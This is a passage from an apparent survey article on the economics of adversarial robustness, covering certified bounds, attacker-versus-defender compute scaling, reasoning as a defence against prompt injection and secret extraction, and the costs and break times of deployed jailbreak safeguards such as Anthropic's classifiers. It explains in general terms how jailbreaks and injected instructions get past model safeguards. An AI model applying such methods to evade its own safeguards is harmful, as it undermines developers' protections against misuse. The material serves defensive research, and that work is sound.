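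On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to a distance of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of test images at a distance of 1.5, whereas the best adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% at 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 14% is a proven minimum, the 73.71% is a measured maximum, and neither system was designed for the other's test. But they show how much protection a developer would have to give up to obtain a proof by this method.

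Certificates also offer no protection against changes outside their budget, which usually include rotations and stickers.

### Certified bounds for language models

Language models make the problem harder because an attacker can replace whole words. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used attacks to find upper bounds on robustness and smoothing to prove lower bounds.

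The researchers tested the attacks with 50 harmful requests on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. With four deterministic defences, the models refused 0% of attacked requests in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence, and 2% in the other. With three randomised defences, the models still refused between 62% and 88%. The researchers identified refusals using a list of standard phrases, so they did not measure how harmful the other responses were.

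For the deterministic defences, the upper bound is almost zero, so no certificate could guarantee much more. Chen and colleagues regard the upper bounds for the randomised defences as loose, because randomness can make the inputs an attacker is looking for harder to find without removing them. They therefore smoothed a safety detector, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and calculated how many changed tokens (words or parts of words) it could provably withstand.

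One version masks each token with probability β and averages the detector's output over many masked copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, the masked copies of the original and altered prompts match only when the mask covers all d of them, which happens with probability βᵈ. If the average score for the original prompt is p_A, the score after the attack is at least

p_A − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, βᵈ is 0.01, so the detector must give the original an average score above 99% for the formula to guarantee anything. With four changed tokens, the score must exceed 99.99%.

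Chen and colleagues measured how many token substitutions anywhere in the prompt each detector could provably withstand, using β = 0.1.

| Model used as detector | Random masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

They also estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change before a request might lose its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, so on these short prompts the best certificates are close to the largest useful guarantee of this kind.

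These certificates depend on an extremely sensitive detector, which flags a prompt if the average score exceeds 0.000046, equivalent to 46 "harmful" votes in a million. When the researchers raised this threshold to 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero. They chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts but did not separately measure how often the detector would block honest users in general.

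Each certificate also took a million samples. A deployed detector could not rely on only a few, because an attacked prompt covered by the guarantee may score barely above the threshold, where only about one run in 22,000 produces a "harmful" vote. Even a unanimous vote over a million samples certifies at most four changed tokens under random masking with β = 0.1, and seven with β = 0.25.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues added a block of padding to each prompt and used β = 0.25. The smoothed Llama-3-8B detector then withstood an average of 6.57 token substitutions with random masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These are averages of changes within the padded region, not limits on the length of an added suffix, whereas the attacks added 20 tokens.

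The gap between the bounds therefore covers attacks that are too large for the certificate to rule out and that current methods have not found, and true robustness could lie anywhere within it. The bounds also do not describe exactly the same quantity, because one comes from attacks on a whole system, scored by its refusals, and the other from certificates for a detector. Chen and colleagues expect, but have not measured, low true robustness against 20 added tokens, because that is enough text to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Such a change alters the correct answer, so it would not strictly count as an adversarial example.

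Better attacks could lower the upper bound, but raising the lower bound probably requires a different kind of certificate. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated number of changes needed to remove its meaning rose much faster than the certified number. They estimated by hand that a detector should tolerate 14.60 changes, while random replacement certified 6.62 and could have certified at most about 7.96 at that noise level. Most of the shortfall comes from adding noise to every token equally, which sometimes erases the words that make a request harmful. A method that protected those words could do better, but nobody has yet found a practical way to prove a tight guarantee for such a method.

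## Language-model experiments that vary attacker and defender compute

Proofs of robustness for language models apply only when a few tokens are changed, but researchers can still measure how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender uses more. A defender can use the extra computation to build a larger model, train a model longer against attacks, or let it reason longer before each answer. If attackers can still succeed by adding very little computation, the defence only postpones attack.

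### Model size on its own

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effects of model size and adversarial training in two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia is the less capable family, but its developers trained every size on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate.

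For six tasks, the researchers turned the models into classifiers with two possible answers. The tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two replies, choose the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords matched, and pick the longer of two words. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models wrote free-text responses to harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had complied.

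Every attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt. The main attack was a white-box search that used gradients to choose ten tokens. The others were a black-box search for 25 tokens and a baseline that tried ten random tokens at a time. The attack success rate counted only inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look less robust.

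Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the white-box attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models were more robust on harmlessness but not on spam. Larger models were also more robust on the free-text task, but the models tested there had already received safety training, so size may not be the only reason.

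Even the favourable results depended on a weak attack, which used ten search steps for three of the Pythia tasks and only two for the others. Howe and colleagues explain in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, that they had to choose the attack strength carefully for each task because more steps raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Increasing model size alone therefore delayed these attacks at best.

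### What more attack compute achieves

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose roughly as a power of the compute used:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants for a particular model, task and attack. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by ten. A success rate of 1% would then rise to 9%, and two further hundredfold increases would take it to 50% and then 91%.

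Because larger models take more compute to attack, Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a fraction of the compute used for pretraining, the model's initial training on general text. Pretraining a Pythia model took about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per parameter. For a billion-parameter model, a millionth of pretraining compute is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which one data-centre GPU can perform in less than a minute. On the spam task, attacks using that fraction succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it, reported as 0.001% of pretraining compute.

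The attack success rate still rose smoothly with attack compute after adversarial training, so some inputs that had withstood a short search had adversarial versions that a longer search could find. The experiments measure how hard adversarial examples are to find, but they cannot show how many inputs have none, because each search tries a tiny fraction of the possible strings. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, and a search of 128 steps with 128 candidates per step tries only 16,384 of them.

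### Adversarial training on text

The researchers trained each classifier in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training inputs, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from unaltered text. They gradually strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 search steps.

After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%. Howe and colleagues report that further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. This is encouraging because adversarial training generally lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, although most of these text tasks are easy.

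Adversarial training also improved robustness with far less compute than enlarging the model did. In the earlier version of the paper, enlarging the model lowered the success rate of a fixed attack on film reviews from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training with less than 2% of the pretraining compute lowered it from 95% to 2%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total than smaller models because each round took more. A model ten times the size would have to need only a tenth of the rounds to use the same total compute, and the number of rounds did not fall that much.

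### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides directly, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach it against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line of slope s means

attack compute = k · (defence compute)ˢ

where k is a constant. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker can cancel a hundredfold increase in defence compute with a tenfold increase, because 100 to the power 0.5 is 10.

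Suppose that after 10¹⁷ FLOPs of adversarial training, an attacker needs 10¹³ FLOPs per input. These numbers are hypothetical, but they fall within the range of the paper's plot for spam. At a slope of 0.5, increasing the defence compute to 10¹⁹ FLOPs raises the attack compute to only 10¹⁴ FLOPs per input. The defender has to add almost 10¹⁹ FLOPs to make the attacker add 9 × 10¹³ for each input.

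The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size. Howe and colleagues do not give the slopes' values, so their results show which side gains when both double their compute, but not how quickly. In the earlier version of the paper, which used a 5% success rate for film reviews, they found rough parity for some tasks and model sizes, while attackers had an advantage for others.

A slope below 1 still means that attacks take more compute as adversarial training continues. The defender also trains once to protect every input, while these attackers had to search separately for each one. In the hypothetical example, an attacker would match the defender's compute after attacking 10,000 inputs at the lower level of training and 100,000 at the higher level. This comparison would not apply to a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse across inputs.

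Adversarial training compares much less favourably with encryption. To make attacks require a million times as much compute, a defender needs a trillion times as much adversarial training at a slope of 0.5, and about 4.6 million times as much at a slope of 0.9. With encryption, the same increase takes about 20 extra bits of key. Adversarial training at these slopes fails the strict standard of Nasr and colleagues, which requires a computational barrier that a determined attacker cannot cross.

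The slopes were lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training against attack strings at the end of a prompt gave the larger models considerable protection against strings inserted 90% of the way through, while some of the smallest models stopped improving. No model gained reliable protection against strings at the beginning. Moving the string is a modest change, and someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually rewrite the entire prompt.

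### Why larger models might still favour the defender

The slope shows what happens when a defender trains one model for longer. Howe and colleagues argue that the comparison between lines for different model sizes matters more in the long run. In their plots, the lines for larger models tended to lie further up and to the left, so the defender could use a smaller share of pretraining compute and force the attacker to use a larger share.

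In a hypothetical example, one model is pretrained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and another with 10²¹. Their developers use 0.1% of that compute for adversarial training, or 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs. An attack on the smaller model takes one ten-millionth of its pretraining compute, or 10¹³ FLOPs, and an attack on the larger one takes three ten-millionths, or 3 × 10¹⁴. Moving from the smaller model to the larger increases defence compute tenfold and attack compute thirtyfold, so the defender gains by this comparison even if the slope for each model is below 1.

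If this trend continued, attacks on large enough models would eventually take more compute than defence, but there are several reasons to doubt this. The spam plot stops at 6.7 billion parameters and the film-review plot at 2.6 billion. The researchers evaluated each model on about 500 inputs, so a 2% success rate corresponds to around ten successful attacks. They also report that larger models kept their initial advantage during adversarial training but did not increase it, and that the Qwen2.5 models differed little by size under a stronger attack. The higher lines may therefore come mostly from an initial advantage that only some models have.

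Larger models are also more attractive targets. Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, judged in a talk on the earlier results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that this roughly offsets the extra difficulty of attacking them. He also said that defence required orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and that adversarial training would have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be viable. One possible improvement is to search for attacks among the model's internal activations instead of its input tokens. Howe and colleagues note that this takes less compute and might move the slopes in the defender's favour.

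### Longer reasoning as a defence

Gleave has since become more optimistic. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the host described him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse and cited the rise of reasoning models as part of what had changed. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a defender can increase inference compute by allowing more steps.

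Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied both how much the models reasoned and the attacker's resources, and did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Attacker's budget | Effect of more reasoning on attack success |
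|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a passage the model must ignore | A particular wrong answer | Prompt length, up to 25 attempts, or optimisation steps | Fell, often towards zero |
| Answering a question from a web page | One particular word | Number of planted instructions | Fell |
| Harmful requests | An answer that breaks policy | Number of attempts | Did not fall reliably |
| Classifying altered images | A wrong label | Images prepared in advance | Fell slightly |

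Zaremba and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ambiguity. In the mathematics tasks, the correct answer is fixed and the prompt states exactly which passage to ignore, so further reasoning gives the model more chances to apply that rule. With harmful requests, attackers often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the policy, and more reasoning cannot resolve that ambiguity. Human evaluators also disagreed about some of these answers.

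The paper compares the model to a judge and the policy to the law. Its experiments show that a model can apply a clear policy more reliably when it has more time, but the paper leaves the writing of that policy to other research. The model must also know the relevant policy and be able to tell instructions from data, and the experiments did not try to improve either.

In some settings, a little extra reasoning at first made attacks more successful, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. The researchers also introduced a type of attack designed to make the model reason less. If it succeeds, it removes the extra computation meant to provide the defence.

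Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning increases the compute needed for every answer. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the model must reason at length about all 10,000 to resist that one. But longer reasoning also improves answers to ordinary questions, so a developer may want much of it anyway. Few of the defences proposed for image classifiers offer that benefit.

### Reasoning that the attacker can read

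Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi models. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they ended the reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

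When they judged only the final answer, the results resembled OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It protected a secret in its prompt against about 60% of extraction attempts at the smaller budget and 80% at the larger. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget.

Increasing the compute budget 160-fold reduced the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B followed from about 65% to 25%, so each halving took roughly 40 times as much compute on average. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, which gave them a clear rule to apply in their reasoning.

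The results reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. They counted an attack as successful if the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted, such as the secret or the response to an injected instruction. By this measure, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter model from the R1 family to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and the models' robustness to harmful requests generally fell by 20 to 40 points.

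Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A real model's risk may vary from token to token and might be concentrated near the start. But adding to a visible text can't remove the leaks already in it, so on this measure extra reasoning can only do harm or make no difference.

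How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. If the attacker wants to divert an agent from its task, an injected instruction that appears in the reasoning does no damage unless the agent acts on it. The falling scores therefore do not show that longer reasoning makes final answers less safe.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' full reasoning, but this does not completely remove the risk. Some models call external tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can cause harm before the final answer appears. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment. They also note that attackers have sometimes persuaded models to reveal hidden reasoning.

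The main tests used fixed collections of attacks, so the attacker did not search for longer when the model reasoned for longer. They show that extra reasoning helps against those prompts, but adaptive attacks have overturned many such results for other defences. The OpenAI study also varied the attacker's resources, which makes it better evidence on how attacker and defender compare.

### Inference compute for models that are already robust

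Images were the clearest technical exception in OpenAI's study. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the highest level of reasoning lowered the attack success rate on altered images only from 46% to 39%. They propose that a model must be able to interpret an attacked input before it can reason about it. If the perturbation has corrupted the model's internal representation of an image, further reasoning relies on false information.

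According to the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), inference compute gives more protection when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain most from extra inference compute.

McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE had light adversarial training of its image encoder at a budget of 2/255, and Delta2 had extensive adversarial training at 8/255. A white-box attacker used PGD to make each model give a wrong description of an object's colour, shape or texture. The defence was a sentence with the correct description and an instruction to trust that sentence over the image. The researchers increased inference compute by repeating the sentence.

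The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 combinations of image and property.

| Model | Budget | No defence | Sentence given once | Sentence given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
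| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, the defence made the attack on Delta2 take about 2.5 times as many steps, compared with 1.4 times for FARE and 1.2 times for LLaVA-v1.5. This fits the hypothesis. The defence also added more steps to the attack on FARE at the smaller budget, where the altered images were closer to FARE's training data.

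Most of Delta2's gain came from adding the sentence once, though. Repeating it five times added only about 12 steps, and the two averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. The experiment is better evidence that robust models can use a helpful instruction than that more inference compute keeps making them more robust. The instruction was also unusually helpful because it contained the right answer, which a deployed system would not have.

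Some of the attacks may not have produced adversarial examples. A budget of 64/255 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to a quarter of its range. In one successful attack on Delta2, the perturbation made a football look like a cube, the attacker's target answer. If people would also see a cube, the model made no error, as with the invalid CIFAR-10 images of Bartoldson and colleagues.

In a second experiment, McDonald and colleagues used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool different models. They compared direct answers of up to five tokens with answers given after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The three smaller models chose from 30 labels and the two larger ones from 1,000, so accuracy cannot be compared between the two groups.

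| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked images, the gain from reasoning was statistically significant only for FARE and Delta2, at a strict threshold of 0.01. LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 6.5 points would have been significant at the more usual 0.05. Its gain differs from FARE's by only six images out of 200, so the contrast among the small models is suggestive at most.

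The attack did not measurably change Delta2's overall accuracy, and reasoning helped it by about the same amount on attacked and clean images. Its gain is therefore the ordinary benefit of reasoning, not extra resistance to attack. The two large models are more informative because the attack did lower their accuracy, by between 36 and 44 points when they answered directly. Reasoning recovered no more than five of those points, so neither the models' size nor the extra inference compute made up for their lack of robustness.

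McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning substantially improved its accuracy on the attacked images only after the researchers had adversarially trained its image encoder. In one case, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times, and the model identified the insect. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and the model gave the wrong answer.

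If the hypothesis is right, inference compute cannot replace adversarial training, and a developer would need both. McDonald and colleagues recommend the combination mainly for models with security applications, because clean accuracy may fall. They tested only models with public weights and leave adversarial training of the largest commercial models to future work.

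## Deployed language-model safeguards: running costs and time to break

Companies have to protect language models that no one can yet prove robust, so Anthropic and OpenAI run safeguard classifiers alongside theirs. Anthropic has published both the running costs of its classifiers and the time people needed to get past them, so the two can be compared.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system with two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it at any point. Both are language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developer can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

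Anthropic first invited 405 participants to attack a prototype, offering them up to $15,000 to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The participants extracted some harmful information, but none of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did.

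Anthropic then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they do not show how robust this lower-overhead version is.

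*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an academic comparison, supports the choice of a separate classifier. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model and 3% of the time against the same model with a guard model (a kind of safeguard classifier). None of the six other safeguards made a substantial difference, so adding layers does not by itself give more protection.

### A cheap probe before an expensive classifier

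After testers found weaknesses in the two-classifier system, Anthropic replaced it with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The new classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

Anthropic built a two-stage cascade to reduce running costs. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

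The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The system works as follows:

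1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system runs the larger classifier. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores also makes the system more robust, because their mistakes tend to differ more than those of two separate classifiers.

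| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic claims a fortyfold saving by comparing the production system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the two-classifier system. Much of it comes from ordinary engineering, since an updated classifier and more efficient software cut the exchange classifier's compute from 150 to about 50. Running that classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would reduce compute further to about 2.8, close to the measured 3.5.

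Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system's overhead is about 1% of the model's compute. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The production system refused 0.05% of requests during a month-long trial on real traffic. This is far below the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but Anthropic's newer version of the two-classifier system had already reached 0.073%, so the cascade accounts for little of the improvement. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Even so, a better design made the safeguard much cheaper to run and apparently more robust, whereas robustness in the image experiments usually came with higher costs or lower clean accuracy.

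### What the vulnerability counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracts answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers of the two-classifier system found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. One tester also found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, but it took 100 hours.

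Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore overstated how well the cascade would withstand the best attackers. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, but no attack that worked on all eight questions.

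The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the production system and the two-classifier system were equally vulnerable per attempt, there would be about a 15% chance that no more than one of their 14 known vulnerabilities turned up in the production system. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between some of the tests.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and used language models to grade the answers, so independent checks are important. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British government testing bodies examined several versions of the classifiers before deployment.

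Attacks that get past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack on the older classifiers and to 32.3% with another. The loss varies so much between attacks that neither attackers nor defenders can rely on it.

A system with more components also has more places for software errors. In the 2025 test, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a fault in the deployment software, not the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such faults can make even a perfect classifier ineffective.

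### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading AI systems, often in partnership with their developers. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried to break.

AISI's 40-fold difference in the time experts needed comes from comparing two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for obtaining help with biological misuse from the earlier model, while an expert working on the later model took more than seven hours to develop a new method. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

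The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. But Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, also reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* a roughly 30-fold difference between kinds of request to a single model, and a roughly tenfold difference between recent models from different companies.

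| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and each figure comes from one skilled team. Still, the pattern suggests that protection depends mainly on how much effort a company has put into guarding against a particular danger. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Similarly, Howe and colleagues found that larger models were only sometimes harder to attack.

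AISI's 2026 results do not show a further rise in attack time. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy analysis by the American think tank CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also reports that AISI took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI needed hours to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a single exchange, and days to extend the method to longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The models and topics differ from those of 2025, so these times do not prove that safeguards have stopped improving.

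Fable 5 also shows that a safeguard's failure can cost the developer much more than the compute needed to run the safeguard. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers had jailbroken the model. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow and not universal. It had already tuned the safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

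### Automated search and the price of a jailbreak

On 17 February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. AISI believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Automation could make attacks much cheaper by replacing scarce expert time with computation that an attacker can buy.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated such costs in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of common jailbreak techniques on each model. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, covering several kinds of weapon and cyberattacks. The lower bounds in the last two rows come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard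 Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The graders did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also missed some successful attacks, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

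The lower bound of $14,200 applies only to this kind of search, which excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI's search found no way past the safeguards of Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one for Fable 5 within hours, and its experts had needed at most six hours for GPT-5.5. The results therefore show large differences in resistance to common attacks, but not what a skilled attacker would have to pay. They also do not show how much automation has lowered the cost of any one attack, because nobody ran the same test with and without automation.

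### Expected gain and cost per success

An attacker who wants money will compare the expected gain with the expected cost. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing models through multi-turn conversations, gives a simple formula for the cost:

cost per success = average spending per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Dividing this by the cost for an undefended model shows how many times more expensive the defence has made a successful attack.

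Failed attempts can account for most of the time spent attacking a safeguard. The person who found the vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which search will succeed should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, although an estimate based on one success is very uncertain.

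Suppose an expert's time costs $150 per hour, and a jailbreak earns a criminal $500 each time it works. The table excludes the cost of running the model.

| Time per success | Cost | Uses needed to make a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (AISI's quickest case) | $25 | 1 |
| 7 hours (AISI's better-protected model) | $1,050 | 3 |
| 1,736 hours (Anthropic's production system) | $260,400 | 521 |

Seven hours of labour is enough to deter the criminal if the jailbreak works only once. If it works 100 times before the developer blocks it, the same labour costs only $10.50 per use and the attack is very profitable. The developer can make the attack unprofitable again by blocking the method after its second use, even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find.

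### The case for accepting delay

Ordinary security relies on this kind of calculation. If guards will arrive within half an hour, a safe only has to withstand a burglar for that long. People buy locks and alarms even though few of them could meet the standard of encryption.

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models also create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use this delay to strengthen the systems attackers are likely to target. The buffer is temporary because the cost of developing a model with the same capability falls over time.

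Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that most organisations should not pay for robust models at all. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack on it succeeds. A robust model stops the attacks but loses z in accuracy. If all errors are equally costly, the two models do equally well when

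z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. By this formula, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than 8% of inputs were attacked.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation allows a loss of 8.7 points at a 1% attack rate. The equation also leaves out training costs, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times those of an ordinary model. Bartoldson and colleagues counted only a ninefold increase for a network of the same size.

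Instead of robust models, Raff and colleagues recommend changes to the surrounding system:

- **Barriers to access.** A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model.
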